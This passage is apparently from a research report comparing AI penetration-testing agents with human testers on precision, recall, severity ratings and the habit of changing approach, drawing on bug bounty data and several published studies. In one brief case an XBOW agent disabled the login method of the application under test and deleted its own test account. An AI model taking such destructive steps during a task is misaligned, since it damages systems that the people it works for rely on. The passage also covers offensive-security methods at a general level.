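| New or pending | 158 | The programme had not decided |
| Duplicate | 208 | Someone had already reported the flaw |
| Informative | 209 | The programme saw no need to act |
| Not applicable | 36 | The report did not qualify |

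The programmes accepted 64% of the reports that were neither duplicates nor undecided (433 of 678). If duplicates count as failures, as they do in the Stanford study, the rate is 49% (433 of 886).

The other 36% may include real flaws, because 209 of those reports were marked "informative". A programme may give a real flaw this status because its rules exclude that type of flaw or because the fault lies in another company's product. XBOW says that many of its informative reports came from programmes with such rules. At most 36 of the 678 reports, about 5%, were false positives if all 209 described real flaws, but up to 36% could have been if none did. XBOW publishes nothing that would narrow this range. Its claim that programme owners confirmed every submission contradicts its own figures.

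XBOW's security staff reviewed every report before submission, to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. They also withdrew most of the 36 "not applicable" reports. The record therefore reflects the work of both the agent and its human reviewers, and XBOW doesn't disclose how many findings the reviewers discarded.

The record also can't show whether the agent exaggerated severity, because XBOW does not give the agent's own ratings to compare with those of programme owners. The owners rated 885 of the agent's recent findings, 6% as critical, 27% as high, 59% as medium and 7% as low.

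### How often people submit invalid reports

Not everyone who looks for vulnerabilities matches the near-perfect precision of the professionals in the Stanford study. Lin and colleagues chose experienced people and paid them a flat fee, whereas bug bounties are open to many more people, who lose little by submitting a wrong report.

The Financial Times (2026) reports that, according to HackerOne, 25% of the reports on its platform flag legitimate vulnerabilities, a share that had held steady over the previous year. Many hunters now use AI, so the other 75% is not a human error rate. Some of those reports may also be duplicates, which make up 30% to 40% of bounty submissions according to *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022).

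Programmes had accepted 41% of XBOW's submissions, even counting duplicates and undecided reports as failures. The agent and its reviewers therefore seem to have done better than the platform's average contributor. The comparison is rough, because XBOW built a system to pick promising targets and concentrated on certain types of flaw.

In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026), the creator of the widely used data transfer program curl, writes that about 15% to 16% of reports to the project led to a confirmed vulnerability in spring 2026. The share was similar in 2024, which he calls "pre-AI". Roughly five in six reports therefore failed to identify a vulnerability in 2024, when people wrote most of them. Some of those reports still had value because they described ordinary bugs.

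By July 2025 the rate had fallen sharply, with only about 5% of that year's reports proving genuine and about 20% recognisably "AI slop" (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*). The other 75% or so were neither genuine nor obviously the work of AI. Stenberg suspected hidden AI use in many of these, so human error accounts for at most about 75% of the reports.

People also submit AI models' mistakes without checking them. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or poor reports generated with AI.

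Payment may encourage this. Stenberg closed curl's paid bounty in January 2026 and later began accepting reports through HackerOne again without rewards, hoping to discourage automated submissions, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026). Report quality soon recovered, but models were improving at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the recovery came from ending the payments.

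### Checking findings before submission

Six false positives and a duplicate got past ARTEMIS's triage module, which tried to reproduce each finding before submission. Lin and colleagues write that the module greatly reduces noise, but they do not report a run without it or say how many findings it stopped.

The other results don't clearly show that ARTEMIS's module helped. CyAgent had no such module, and the assessors accepted 8 of its 12 findings (67%), compared with 68% for ARTEMIS. But ARTEMIS attempted harder attacks, which may have given it more opportunities to be wrong, so its precision might have been even lower without the module.

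Reproducing a finding can't catch a mistake that the checker also makes. A module that repeats a failed login and checks only the status code will receive "200 OK" again and confirm the false finding. The check for duplicates can also miss a repeated finding when the wording changes. A1 reported that anyone could read 14 shared folders on one machine, then submitted a broader finding about shared folders on 18 machines, which the assessors marked as a duplicate.

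XBOW tries to avoid shared mistakes by using what it calls validators. Some are language models, but others are ordinary programs written to confirm one type of flaw. For a flaw that lets an attacker run a script in a visitor's browser, for example, the validator opens the page in an automated browser and checks whether the script ran, so the result doesn't depend on a model's reading of the evidence. Such programs work best when a successful attack leaves a sign they can recognise. Judging whether a user should have been allowed to see a document is harder to automate, because the answer depends on the owner's intentions.

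XBOW used validators and human reviewers, but its record still includes 209 reports marked informative and 36 that did not qualify. An automated browser can prove that a script ran, but whether this counts depends on the programme's rules.

A second agent can also try to disprove a finding. The software company Splunk uses a related method for the bug bounty reports it receives. Two AI reviewers examine a report separately, using different models when possible, and the system compares their conclusions only after both finish. If the reviewers disagree or lack proof, the system does not post a verdict.

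Splunk's rules also guard against rejecting real vulnerabilities. A reviewer can't dismiss a report as false just because the evidence is weak, but must show that the claim is wrong. An agent told to find fault may raise objections that are plausible but mistaken, as the original agent's findings may be. Splunk gives no error rates for these safeguards, so their effect is unknown.

In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, AI tools produced thousands of raw findings about six open-source projects, which the companies filtered down to 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). The discarded findings may have included duplicates and trivial problems as well as false findings.

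Stricter checking may also discard real flaws, trading recall for precision. In the trials by Conde and colleagues, running an agent repeatedly helped find more flaws, but some agents also accumulated so many false positives that repeated testing might become impractical. A filter therefore has to remove the same false finding each time it recurs.

### Newer models

The newest large set of figures comes from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic and about 50 partners use the company's Claude Mythos Preview model to look for flaws in important software. Its public figures cover open-source code, not live networks, and no professionals independently examined the same code for comparison. The figures can show how reliable a 2026 model's reports are, but not how the model would have performed in the Stanford study.

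By 2 November 2026, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Claude models and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, according to Anthropic's dashboard (2026). This rate is not directly comparable to the professionals' 97% in the Stanford study because it includes duplicates and real bugs that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). The reviewed findings were also not a random sample. Anthropic prioritises those rated high or critical, and more than 31,000 other candidates remained unreviewed.

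The security company VulnCheck doubts the 94.2% figure in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), noting that Anthropic's public ledger marks 1,654 findings as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. These numbers do not refute the rate, because Anthropic counts a duplicate of a real flaw as a true positive. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, concludes that VulnCheck's criticism is partly sound and partly based on a misreading of the figures.

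Duplicates are still a weakness. Of the 7,349 findings that have entered the ledger, 1,654 (23%) are duplicates, meaning that Anthropic later recognised each as the same bug as another of its own findings. VulnCheck gets a rate of 4.4% because it divides by all 37,966 candidates, including those that have not entered the ledger and so could not have been labelled duplicates.

Severity remains a clearer problem than false positives. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, reviewers had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but agreed that only 1,094 were high or critical. Almost a third of the real flaws were therefore less serious than the model had estimated. The sample left out flaws that the model had rated medium or low, so it could show only where the model overrated severity.

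Maintainers, who know how people use their software, disagreed with the model more often. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among findings both had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers called only 51.3% that serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. His comparison leaves out the many findings that maintainers have not rated, but it is consistent with Anthropic's own figures.

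Anthropic also reports that Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner that runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs in its own systems. Cloudflare's team considered the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but neither company gives the rates, so this is an informed opinion rather than a measurement.

A more detailed record comes from curl, which joined Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. Its reports reach maintainers without human review, as Cornelißen (2026), in *OSS Scanner*, notes. In November 2026 the service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the maintainers' verdicts:

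| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner identified a real bug in 41 of the 45 cases, but only 5 were vulnerabilities. Its precision was therefore 91% if any real bug counts as a valid finding, which is close to the rates Anthropic reports for Glasswing, but 11% if only vulnerabilities count. The scanner rated 44 of the cases low severity and one medium, so it did not exaggerate severity much. Its main mistake was to treat ordinary bugs as security problems. The completely wrong report could have caused harm, because its recommended fix would have replaced correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability described in the report.

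Stenberg compares the batch with the other vulnerability reports curl received in 2026. About 43% of those described ordinary bugs, and more than 11% described confirmed vulnerabilities. If the confirmed share was near the 15% to 16% he reported in the spring, about two-fifths of the other reports identified no new problem, compared with 9% of the scanner's. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, so fewer of the scanner's findings counted as vulnerabilities. Almost all of curl's reporters now use AI, so the other reports are not a human baseline.

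## What each side misses

A test report doesn't show which flaws the tester missed, so researchers find them by comparing the report with a list of known flaws, other testers' reports or a log of the test. Usually only the log can show why the tester missed a flaw.

Coverage is how much of a system a tester has examined, and for which kinds of flaw. It differs from recall because a tester can examine a page closely and still miss a flaw in it.

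Testers miss flaws for three main reasons. In a coverage failure, the tester never examines the flawed machine or page. In a recognition failure, the tester examines it but doesn't see that it is vulnerable. In an execution failure, the tester suspects the flaw but can't exploit it. The remedies differ because more time, for example, can improve coverage but does little for a tester who doesn't know what the flaw looks like.

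A tester who finds a flaw but fails to exploit it misses it only if they then leave it out of the report. In the Stanford study, testers who confirmed a flaw but couldn't exploit it lost points but still got credit for the finding. In a capture-the-flag challenge, they would get no credit without the flag.

### How little the professionals' findings overlapped

The ten professionals in the Stanford study found 49 distinct valid vulnerabilities. Lin and colleagues report that most participants found the same two flaws, while only one or two people found most of the others. The two common ones appear to be a remote-control page that needed no password and the factory passwords on Dell server controllers. These account for about 14 of the professionals' 69 valid findings. The remaining 55 or so findings covered the other 47 flaws, so at least about four-fifths of the 49 flaws had only one finder.

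P1 and P4 had the most valid findings, with 13 each, or about 27% of the 49 flaws the professionals found together. The average professional found about 7, or 14%.

These percentages overstate true recall, because the 49 flaws leave out any that all ten professionals missed, and the small overlap between their findings suggests that there were many. Judging by the titles in the study's list of findings, at most three of P1's 13 flaws also appear in the other professionals' reports. If three do, P1 found 3 of the 39 flaws that the other nine reported, or 8%. If those 39 were a fair sample of the network's flaws, P1's true recall would be closer to 8% than to 27%. They are probably not quite a fair sample, because P1 knew the public part of the network unusually well, and people who work on different parts of a network find fewer of the same flaws than they would by chance.

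The size of the network explains much of what the professionals missed. Ten hours divided among 8,000 machines is 4.5 seconds each. A scanner can reach every machine in ten hours, but a person can look closely at only a few. Many of the missed flaws must therefore have been on machines the professional never examined closely, and a different professional would have picked different machines. Even so, every professional found at least one critical flaw.

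The two ARTEMIS runs, which used the same scaffold with different models, also had few findings in common. A1 had six valid findings and A2 had nine, but only factory passwords and open shared folders clearly appear in both lists. A client who paid for both runs would have learned almost as much from the second as from the first.

### A flaw the agents missed and one the people missed

Some machines on the network had a small attached device that lets a person operate the computer remotely through a web page. On several Windows machines the page needed no password, so anyone who opened it could take control. The assessors rated this flaw critical and gave it the lowest possible difficulty, 1 out of 10 for both detection and exploitation. Lin and colleagues report that eight of the ten professionals found it, but their list has only seven entries that clearly match.

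ARTEMIS missed the flaw even though it found one of the devices. It searched the web for known flaws in the device's software, reported some weak web settings, which the assessors rated medium, and then moved on. The flaw is obvious to a person as soon as the page shows another computer's desktop, but ARTEMIS had no graphical browser and had to infer from text what the page did. Lin and colleagues blame the miss on this limitation and on the agent's habit of submitting a finding at once instead of looking further.

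Both ARTEMIS configurations exploited a vulnerability in an old Dell server controller that six professionals missed. The six found the same vulnerability in a controller with a modern web page, but the older one's outdated encryption made current browsers refuse to load its page. Lin and colleagues say that people gave up when their browsers failed. Both ARTEMIS configurations connected with a command-line tool, which can skip the security check that stopped the browsers.

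The professionals clearly knew how to recognise and exploit this flaw, because six of them had done so elsewhere. They missed it on the old controller through a failure of coverage, because they never saw its page. They could have avoided this, since their virtual machines came with the same command-line tools that ARTEMIS used. The difference was habit, as people normally open a web page in a browser and may stop at an error message, whereas ARTEMIS used text commands from the start.

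In both cases the flaw was easy, and who found it depended on how each side usually views a web page. Difficulty ratings don't capture this. Both ARTEMIS runs missed a flaw rated 1 out of 10, and all ten professionals missed a flaw on one machine that six of them had already found on another.

### The hint trials

Lin and colleagues also tested whether ARTEMIS could find four flaws it had missed. Besides the remote-control page, these were a mail server that let anyone send properly signed email, a database flaw that exposed login details, and a staff directory flaw that let an attacker plant a script in someone's profile. The A1 configuration searched for each flaw at five levels of help, ranging from a detailed hint to being told only which machine to search. Each attempt had a two-hour limit.

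ARTEMIS found each flaw at least once. Lin and colleagues infer that it struggles mainly with recognising patterns of vulnerability rather than with technical execution. They reason that if an agent can carry out an attack once someone points it in the right direction, it must already have had the skill.

The trials give some support to the second half of that inference. ARTEMIS carried out all four attacks, so none was beyond its technical ability. But it found the target in only 8 of 20 attempts. In another 4 it ran out of time without submitting anything, and in the remaining 8 it submitted only other flaws.

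ARTEMIS made only one attempt at each combination of flaw and hint level, so luck could account for much of the pattern. If the hints made no difference and ARTEMIS had a 40% chance of success on every attempt, it would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of finding a given flaw at least once in five attempts, and about a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of finding all four. It would therefore probably have found each flaw at some hint level even if the hints were useless.

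The remote-control page shows the problem most clearly. In the results table, ARTEMIS found this flaw with the medium hint and when it knew only which machine to examine, but failed with the most detailed hint. (This contradicts the paper's text, which reports success with the medium and high hints.) More information should not make a flaw harder to recognise, so the failure with the detailed hint points to chance, lack of time or trouble with execution. Trouble with execution is plausible because the page was designed for a mouse and screen.

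ARTEMIS's success without a real hint is also hard to attribute to recognition. Nobody told it what kind of flaw to look for, but it had up to two hours for one machine, compared with ten hours for 8,000 in the main test. Closer attention to the right machine may have been enough. Lin and colleagues noticed that ARTEMIS was less likely to find the target when it submitted more findings, probably because it moved on after reporting something minor, which has little to do with its knowledge of vulnerabilities.

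The professionals had no hint trials, and a hint might have helped them just as much, so the results can't show that recognition is a particular weakness of agents. P2 reported all four flaws that Lin and colleagues used to study ARTEMIS's weaknesses. Judging by the titles, none of the other nine professionals reported the mail server or database flaw, and only P5 among them reported the one in the staff directory.

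### Stronger evidence about recognition

Code review is a better test of recognition because it removes most of the search. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a vulnerability into a widely used program such as Firefox or OpenSSL. The agents saw the change and the surrounding code but no description of the flaw. A finding counted only if it correctly explained the flaw's cause.

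Recall ranged from 32.5% for MiniMax M3 to 78.1% for Grok 4.6. In 68% of the misses, the agent reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but explained it wrongly. For example, one change to curl left the program pointing at memory it had already released. All eight models reported a problem in the right file, but four described it as a failure to release memory.

In these cases, the agents almost always reached the right file, because it was part of the change they were reviewing, but they failed to recognize the flaw. Reporting a flaw with the wrong explanation is still more useful than reporting nothing, since a developer who investigates may notice the real problem. But the developer could also make a needless repair and leave the vulnerability in place.

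The agents found about half of the logic errors, compared with nearly three-quarters of the memory errors. They also found about 70% of flaws whose cause lay in one file, but less than 40% of those whose cause was spread over five or more. Yang and colleagues note that the type of flaw varied with the program, so the programs themselves may explain some of the difference.

Different models tended to miss the same flaws. All eight missed 23 of the 265, whereas about 0.05 would be expected if their misses were independent. Some flaws are harder to find than others, which would produce this overlap even if the models shared no blind spot. A specialised scaffold from Anthropic completed its review of 22 of the 23 and found six, at about ten times the usual cost.

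The study does not allow a fair comparison with people, because Yang and colleagues chose only changes that developers had accepted. Any human review had therefore failed in all 265 cases. Reading source code also differs from probing a running system, where an agent first has to find the right place to look.

*Big Enough to Break Out* gives examples of the same problem from penetration tests on practice machines. It examines three runs in which an older agent stalled. In two of them, the agent had the evidence it needed but misread it. In one, it found a file whose name was the password it needed, but tried the file's contents as the password. In the other, it recovered the address of a hidden web page and took it for a memory address.

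The same researchers tried to help agents by keeping a record of the areas they had already explored. The record didn't improve results, but this was a weak test of whether coverage matters. The older agent used the record only on a machine it could already break into. The newer agent, which succeeded on every machine, never repeated a search task, so there was no repetition to correct.

### What a second tester or a second run adds

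Combining testers' reports helps when the testers miss different flaws. In XBOW's 2024 experiment, the five human testers together solved 87.5% of the 104 challenges, only three more challenges than the principal tester or XBOW's system solved alone (85% each). In the Stanford study, by contrast, the other nine professionals added 36 flaws to P1's 13.

Weaker testers probably contribute more on a large network mainly because there is more to search. Even a weaker tester can help there by examining a machine that nobody else has looked at. XBOW's testers all knew which websites to attack and that each one held a flag, so they had little chance to overlook the right place. The weaker testers mostly failed on challenges that the strongest one could solve.

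XBOW doesn't say which challenges only one side solved, but its results by difficulty show that the system and the principal tester missed different ones. The two solved the same number overall, but the principal tester did best on the hard challenges, while the system beat every person on the easy and medium ones. The system failed on 16 challenges and the five people together failed on 13, so a combined team would have solved at least 91 and possibly all 104.

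Running the same agent again can have a similar effect. In their May 2026 trials on three practice applications, Conde and colleagues tested Strix and PentAGI, another open-source scaffold, with four models each, and Claude Code with one. Each of the nine combinations attacked each application three times. Every run started from a fresh installation, and the agent received only a web address and an instruction to find everything.

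None of the nine found all the known flaws in a single run. Conde and colleagues show recall only in charts, but it is possible to work out approximate values from the differences they publish. Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a precision 14.2 points higher than Claude Code's 81.2%, a recall 18.8 points lower and an F1 score 16.8 points lower. Only one pair of recall values fits these figures:

| | Precision | Recall in one run |
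|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 81% | about 45% |
| Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95% | about 26% |

In a typical run, even the agent with the best overall score missed more than half of the known flaws, and the more precise agent missed about three-quarters. Nearly everything in the Strix report was true, but a client who took it for a complete list would have been badly misled.

Combining three runs of Strix with Claude Sonnet raised its recall from 26% to roughly 50%, while its precision stayed comparatively high. Recall would have stayed at 26% if every run had found the same flaws, and would have reached about 60% (1 − 0.74³) if each flaw had had an independent 26% chance of being found in each run. The result is much closer to the second figure, so many of the flaws this agent missed in a single run were missed by chance, not because it was unable to find them. The agents kept no memory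 between runs, so the gain came from random variation in where they looked and what they tried.

PentAGI benefited less from combining runs. When Conde and colleagues pooled three runs that used the same model, false positives accumulated so quickly that PentAGI's F0.5 score, which favours precision, fell below its single-run average. On two of the three applications, even its F1 score fell.

### Two commercial agents on the same applications

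In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, published by the security consultancy Doyensec in May 2026, Carettoni and Trummer compared commercial agents from Aikido and XBOW on two open-source web applications. They picked the applications, one for collecting user feedback and one for displaying photographs, at random from a list of 442. They bought a $4,000 test of each application from each company, supplied the source code, and checked every finding by hand.

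| | Aikido | XBOW |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 51 | 32 |
| False positives | 2 | 1 |
| Valid findings | 49 | 31 |
| Precision | 96% | 97% |
| Valid findings the other agent also made | 7 | 7 |
| Valid findings only this agent made | 42 | 24 |

Carettoni and Trummer give false-positive figures of 4% and 3%, calculated by dividing false positives by valid findings. Dividing by all submitted findings gives almost the same result. Both agents were about as precise as the professionals in the Stanford study, although on much smaller targets and with access to the source code. Their severity ratings were a bigger problem. Reviewers changed 25 of the 80 ratings for valid findings, lowering 23 of them. This is better evidence that agents exaggerate severity than the handful of errors in the Stanford study.

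The agents shared only 7 of 73 distinct findings, or just under 10%. XBOW's relative recall was 31 ÷ 73, or 42%, but it found only 7 of the 49 flaws that Aikido had shown to exist, or 14%. Aikido found 7 of XBOW's 31, or 23%. As with P1 in the Stanford study, the share of another tester's flaws that an agent finds is much lower than its relative recall.

The true overlap is probably somewhat larger. Carettoni and Trummer compared the two lists quickly at the end of the project and suspected that a closer look would reveal more matches. For example, both agents reported missing or badly configured security headers, but this did not count as a match because they listed only some of the same headers. Seven of XBOW's findings on the feedback application shared one underlying cause, so its list contained fewer separate problems than findings.

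Some of XBOW's misses may have come from the test setup. Its service accepted only one user account per test, and the company's support staff recommended using an administrator account. An agent with one account can't easily check whether an ordinary user can read another user's private data. The reviewers also had to block parts of the feedback application after the agent disabled its own login method and deleted its own test account, so the agent could not look for flaws there.

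Aikido paid for the study. Carettoni and Trummer say that the company had no part in collecting or presenting the results, but that it had a say in some of the conditions, including the price level. It could also decide whether to publish the full report or only quote from it. Frelas writes in *Aikido vs XBOW*, on Aikido's website: "We commissioned this benchmark because we thought it would show Aikido performing well." The random choice of applications and the manual checks make the false-positive counts fairly credible. Aikido's lead in valid findings deserves more caution because it comes from one test of each application, under conditions that suited Aikido's product better. The small overlap favours neither company, so the sponsorship gives less reason to doubt it.

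How agents organise their search can also affect which flaws they find. PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, describes an Anthropic experiment in which 45 agents looked for vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects and coordinated through a shared forum. They found many flaws that agents with separate assignments had missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little.

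Neither Conde and colleagues nor Carettoni and Trummer had people test the applications that the agents tested. Their results show that agents miss many flaws and that different agents miss different ones, but a professional with the same time and budget might have missed more or fewer. Carettoni and Trummer did not try to count the flaws that both agents missed, and they suggest that future research compare agents with human testers of varying skill.

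## Changing approach and choosing where to look

A tester who knows a lot about vulnerabilities can still miss one by searching in the wrong place or sticking with a method that isn't working. In this comparison, creativity means switching to a different kind of approach or a different place to look, rather than varying the current one. An agent that tries a hundred passwords on one login page is only varying its approach. If it then searches the company's public documents for a password, it has changed where it looks.

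Creativity in this sense is separate from knowledge, speed and skill at multi-step work. The January 2026 study by Wiz Research and Irregular has examples of agents doing well at all three. On a practice website modelled on a real breach at a bank, an agent identified the site's web framework from the timestamp and layout of an ordinary error page, went straight to a known weakness in that framework and captured the flag in six steps. Its first idea was right, so it never had to look for another. On a different website, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the public developer documentation, used it to obtain a login token and opened a protected chat with the token. This took 23 steps, but each step made the next one clear.

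### An open folder and a public code history

The agents did worse where nothing on the site pointed to the flaw. One website had a folder of uploaded files that anyone on the internet could open. Testers can look for such folders with standard programs that try long lists of common names, and Wiz Research and Irregular say an experienced person would find this one quickly. The agents wrote their own scripts and word lists instead. An agent whose list lacked the word "uploads" missed the folder and moved on to more sophisticated attacks, such as looking for weaknesses in the site's cryptography.

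This was one of the three sites on which the models succeeded in only 30% to 60% of runs, so the outcome depended heavily on whether a list included one word. The agents did change approach after the folder search failed, but their mistake was moving on before they had searched thoroughly. A standard word list would probably have prevented it. Wiz Research and Irregular instead treat the failure as a limit on the agents' creativity.

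The one challenge that no model solved in any run is better evidence of a lack of creativity. Login details for the target website were in the history of public code on GitHub, a service where programmers store and share their work. The agents needed to search old versions of the code across several projects, but they kept attacking the website itself. A longer word list would not have helped, because they needed to think of a different source.

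The instructions may have contributed to this failure. Wiz Research and Irregular pointed each agent at a website and told it to find and exploit a vulnerability there, but the login details were elsewhere. A careful professional with the same instructions might have asked whether the public code was in scope. Runs with a prompt that allowed outside sources could have measured the effect of the wording, but Wiz Research and Irregular report no such runs.

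### A real incident

Wiz Research and Irregular also used an agent to investigate a real intrusion. Wiz's monitoring software had detected a Linux server calling an Amazon AI service with software that identified itself as running on a Mac. The server's public address showed only a blank error page. An initial search for hidden pages, using a list of about 60,000 names, found a few directories, which the investigators gave to the agent. Their joint report gives the number of directories as three, while *AI Agents vs Humans*, Wiz Research's version of the report, gives it as about five.

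The agent made about 500 tool calls in an hour. It tried several kinds of attack on the directories it had received and concluded that they contained a sophisticated flaw in how the server unpacked data, but none of the attacks worked. A human investigator then searched the server again with a list of 350,000 names and, in about five minutes, found a messaging program's control page that still accepted the factory password.

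The comparison was less even than those times make it look. The person had watched the agent fail, and so had reason to think the answer lay elsewhere. The person also started from just the server's address, while the agent started from someone else's partial results. Wiz Research and Irregular conclude that an agent in this position sometimes limits its search to the area it has been given. They did not report running the agent without the directories, so we can't tell from this case whether it would otherwise have searched more widely.

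The person used the same kind of search that had produced the original directories, with a list nearly six times as long. The useful decision was to repeat that search instead of trusting its results. Once the person found the page, the rest was easy, and an agent could probably have done it, since both ARTEMIS runs in the Stanford study found factory passwords.

### Choosing among several targets

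Wiz Research and Irregular ran a broad-scope trial in which agents searched the whole domain of practice websites. The agents no longer solved all nine challenges. They often found several flags in one run, but each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much as on a single website, though still only $1 to $10.

Some extra cost is unavoidable because an agent has to find the websites before it can attack them. Wiz Research and Irregular mainly blame how the agents spread their effort. The agents jumped between sites, checked for superficial problems and were less likely to follow a promising lead in depth. The human tester narrowed the search when something looked interesting.

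In both the incident and the broad-scope trial, agents misjudged which leads deserved more time. The agent in the incident spent an hour on an area that yielded nothing, and changing approach more often would have helped. It would have made the results worse in the broad-scope trial, where agents left areas in which more work would have produced results.

### Results by difficulty

If creativity is people's main advantage, they should do best on hard problems, where the obvious approach is least likely to work. This fits XBOW's 2024 experiment, in which the principal tester beat the company's system only on the hardest challenges.

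XBOW attributes the principal tester's lead on hard challenges to human creativity and understanding of context, but does not describe what the tester did differently. Hard challenges may also require rarer knowledge or more steps. The principal tester had more than 20 years of experience, and the other four professionals did worse than the system even on the hard challenges.

A newer agent has since passed the principal tester's overall score of 85%. Deng and colleagues ran PentestGPT v2 with Claude Opus 4.5 on the same 104 challenges, and it solved 91% in the best of three trials and 89% on average. XBOW had published the challenges by then, so the model may have seen solutions in training. According to Deng and colleagues, the agent failed five of the nine remaining challenges because they required creative combinations of attacks that were not in its reference library.

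The NeuroGrid results are harder to interpret. Hack The Box reports that AI-assisted teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of human-only teams overall, 2.84 times among the top 25%, 2.3 times among the top 10% and 1.69 times among the top 5%. It concludes that the best people keep an advantage in creative work. But the ratio has to shrink as teams improve, because no team can solve more than 100% of the challenges. If the best human-only teams solved half of them, for example, the ratio could not exceed 2.

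AI-assisted teams solved very easy challenges at 2.4 times the rate of human-only teams. This ratio rose to 3.89 on medium challenges, then fell to 2.97 on hard ones. Hack The Box attributes the drop to a "Creativity Moat", meaning that hard challenges require original reasoning that AI lacks, but AI-assisted teams still solved those challenges at nearly three times the human-only rate.

The strongest sign of a human advantage comes from the best teams' results. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, four more than the best AI-assisted team, and there were three challenges that no AI-assisted team solved. However, the contest had eight times as many human-only teams, which gave people many more chances to produce an exceptional result. If every team had a 1% chance of solving a certain challenge, there would be about a 30% chance that none of the 120 AI-assisted teams solved it,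 while at least one of the 958 human-only teams almost certainly would.

Hack The Box also names coding and the analysis of compiled programs as creative fields in which elite human-only teams nearly matched AI-assisted ones. But its ratios for those fields, 2.09 and 2.17, are far from parity and higher than the elite average of 1.69. Some of the AI-assisted teams' creative ideas may also have come from their human supervisors.

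### "AI iterates; humans pivot"

Wiz Research and Irregular sum up what they saw as "AI iterates; humans pivot". The phrase means that agents respond to failure with variations of the same method, while people recognise a dead end and change strategy. It also suggests that the difference is inherent to AI and people. If so, it should persist with other instructions, tools, testers and models.

Other researchers have seen agents repeatedly vary one approach. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, the older agent, which used the open model Kimi K2.5, stuck with a failing approach at some point in all three of its stalled runs. The researchers did not count a new username, file path, word list or command option as a different approach. On one machine, the agent spent about six rounds trying variations of a single way to gain full control.

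Deng and colleagues describe a similar failure by the original PentestGPT, which had obtained the scrambled form of an administrator's password. It tried and failed 47 times to recover the password and never took into account the scrambled text's unusual format, which offered a way to log in without the password.

But agents do sometimes change approach. The agent in the Wiz and Irregular study looked somewhere else entirely when it turned from a website to its own test environment. Even the agent in the real incident tried several methods, though always on the same directories. Deng and colleagues examined 200 failed runs and attributed 16% of the failures to committing too early to one path and another 12% to the opposite mistake, gathering information without ever acting on it.

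The evidence that human testers change approach is weaker. On the practice websites, it comes from one experienced tester, and Wiz Research and Irregular provide no log or timings of that person's work. Deng and colleagues write that experienced testers know when to abandon a failing approach, but they did not measure this.

Professionals in the Stanford study sometimes failed to change approach. They gave up on the old Dell controller when their browsers would not load its page, although a command-line tool would have worked.

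In *A Human Study of Cognitive Biases in Web Application Security*, Yang, Grandel and colleagues (2025) gave 17 university students a website with eight flags hidden behind three types of flaw. They conclude that participants tended to keep exploring the same type, and the two most common pairs of consecutively captured flags each involved a single type. But when the researchers included attempts as well as captures, the most common sequence was a switch from one type to another. The results therefore don't establish a strong tendency either to stay with one type of flaw or to switch.

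Skilled attackers may also stick with dead ends. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments and the data they produced. In each experiment, 19 or 20 skilled attackers spent two eight-hour days in a simulated company network. In two of the experiments, the researchers planted lures designed to exploit several biases, including the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue with something because of the effort already spent. The paper shows that researchers take this human weakness seriously, but it does not measure how often skilled people keep following a dead end.

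### Instructions, tools and scaffolds

Starting information can help an agent as well as mislead it. In RAND's 2026 tests, Sperisen and colleagues saw one model build on another model's progress on a target, which saved time and money. In the Wiz and Irregular incident, earlier results led the agent to look in the wrong place. A person given a colleague's misleading notes might make the same mistake, but neither study gave people and agents the same notes.

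An agent's results also depend on its tools. Wiz Research and Irregular say that the models needed specific prompting to use specialised software, and that adapting the agent could have improved its results on the open folder. A scaffold could run a standard search for hidden pages at the start of every test, without relying on the model to start one.

A scaffold can also tell an agent when to reconsider. PentestGPT v2 gives each possible line of attack a difficulty score between 0 and 1:

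Difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled from 0 for the shortest path under consideration to 1 for the longest. E is the strength of the evidence, which ranges from 0.3 for a speculative idea to 1 for a confirmed break-in. C is the share of the model's context window, or working memory, already in use. S is the success rate on the path so far. The agent attacks if the path's score is below 0.3 and gathers more information if it is above 0.6. Between those values, the model chooses which to do. The scaffold drops a path if its score is still above 0.8 after three attempts.

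Suppose a path starts with H = 0.5, E = 0.8, C = 0.1 and S = 0.5. Its score is 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.33, so the model may decide to attack. Suppose that after repeated failures the path looks like the longest one available (H = 1), the evidence seems weaker (E = 0.5), more of the context is in use (C = 0.3) and S has fallen to 0.1. The score is now 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.06 + 0.18 = 0.69, and the scaffold sends the agent back to look for alternatives.

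Deng and colleagues compared this system with the original PentestGPT on 13 practice machines:

| Average per machine | PentestGPT | PentestGPT v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Paths explored | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Steps before changing path | 12.4 | 5.1 |
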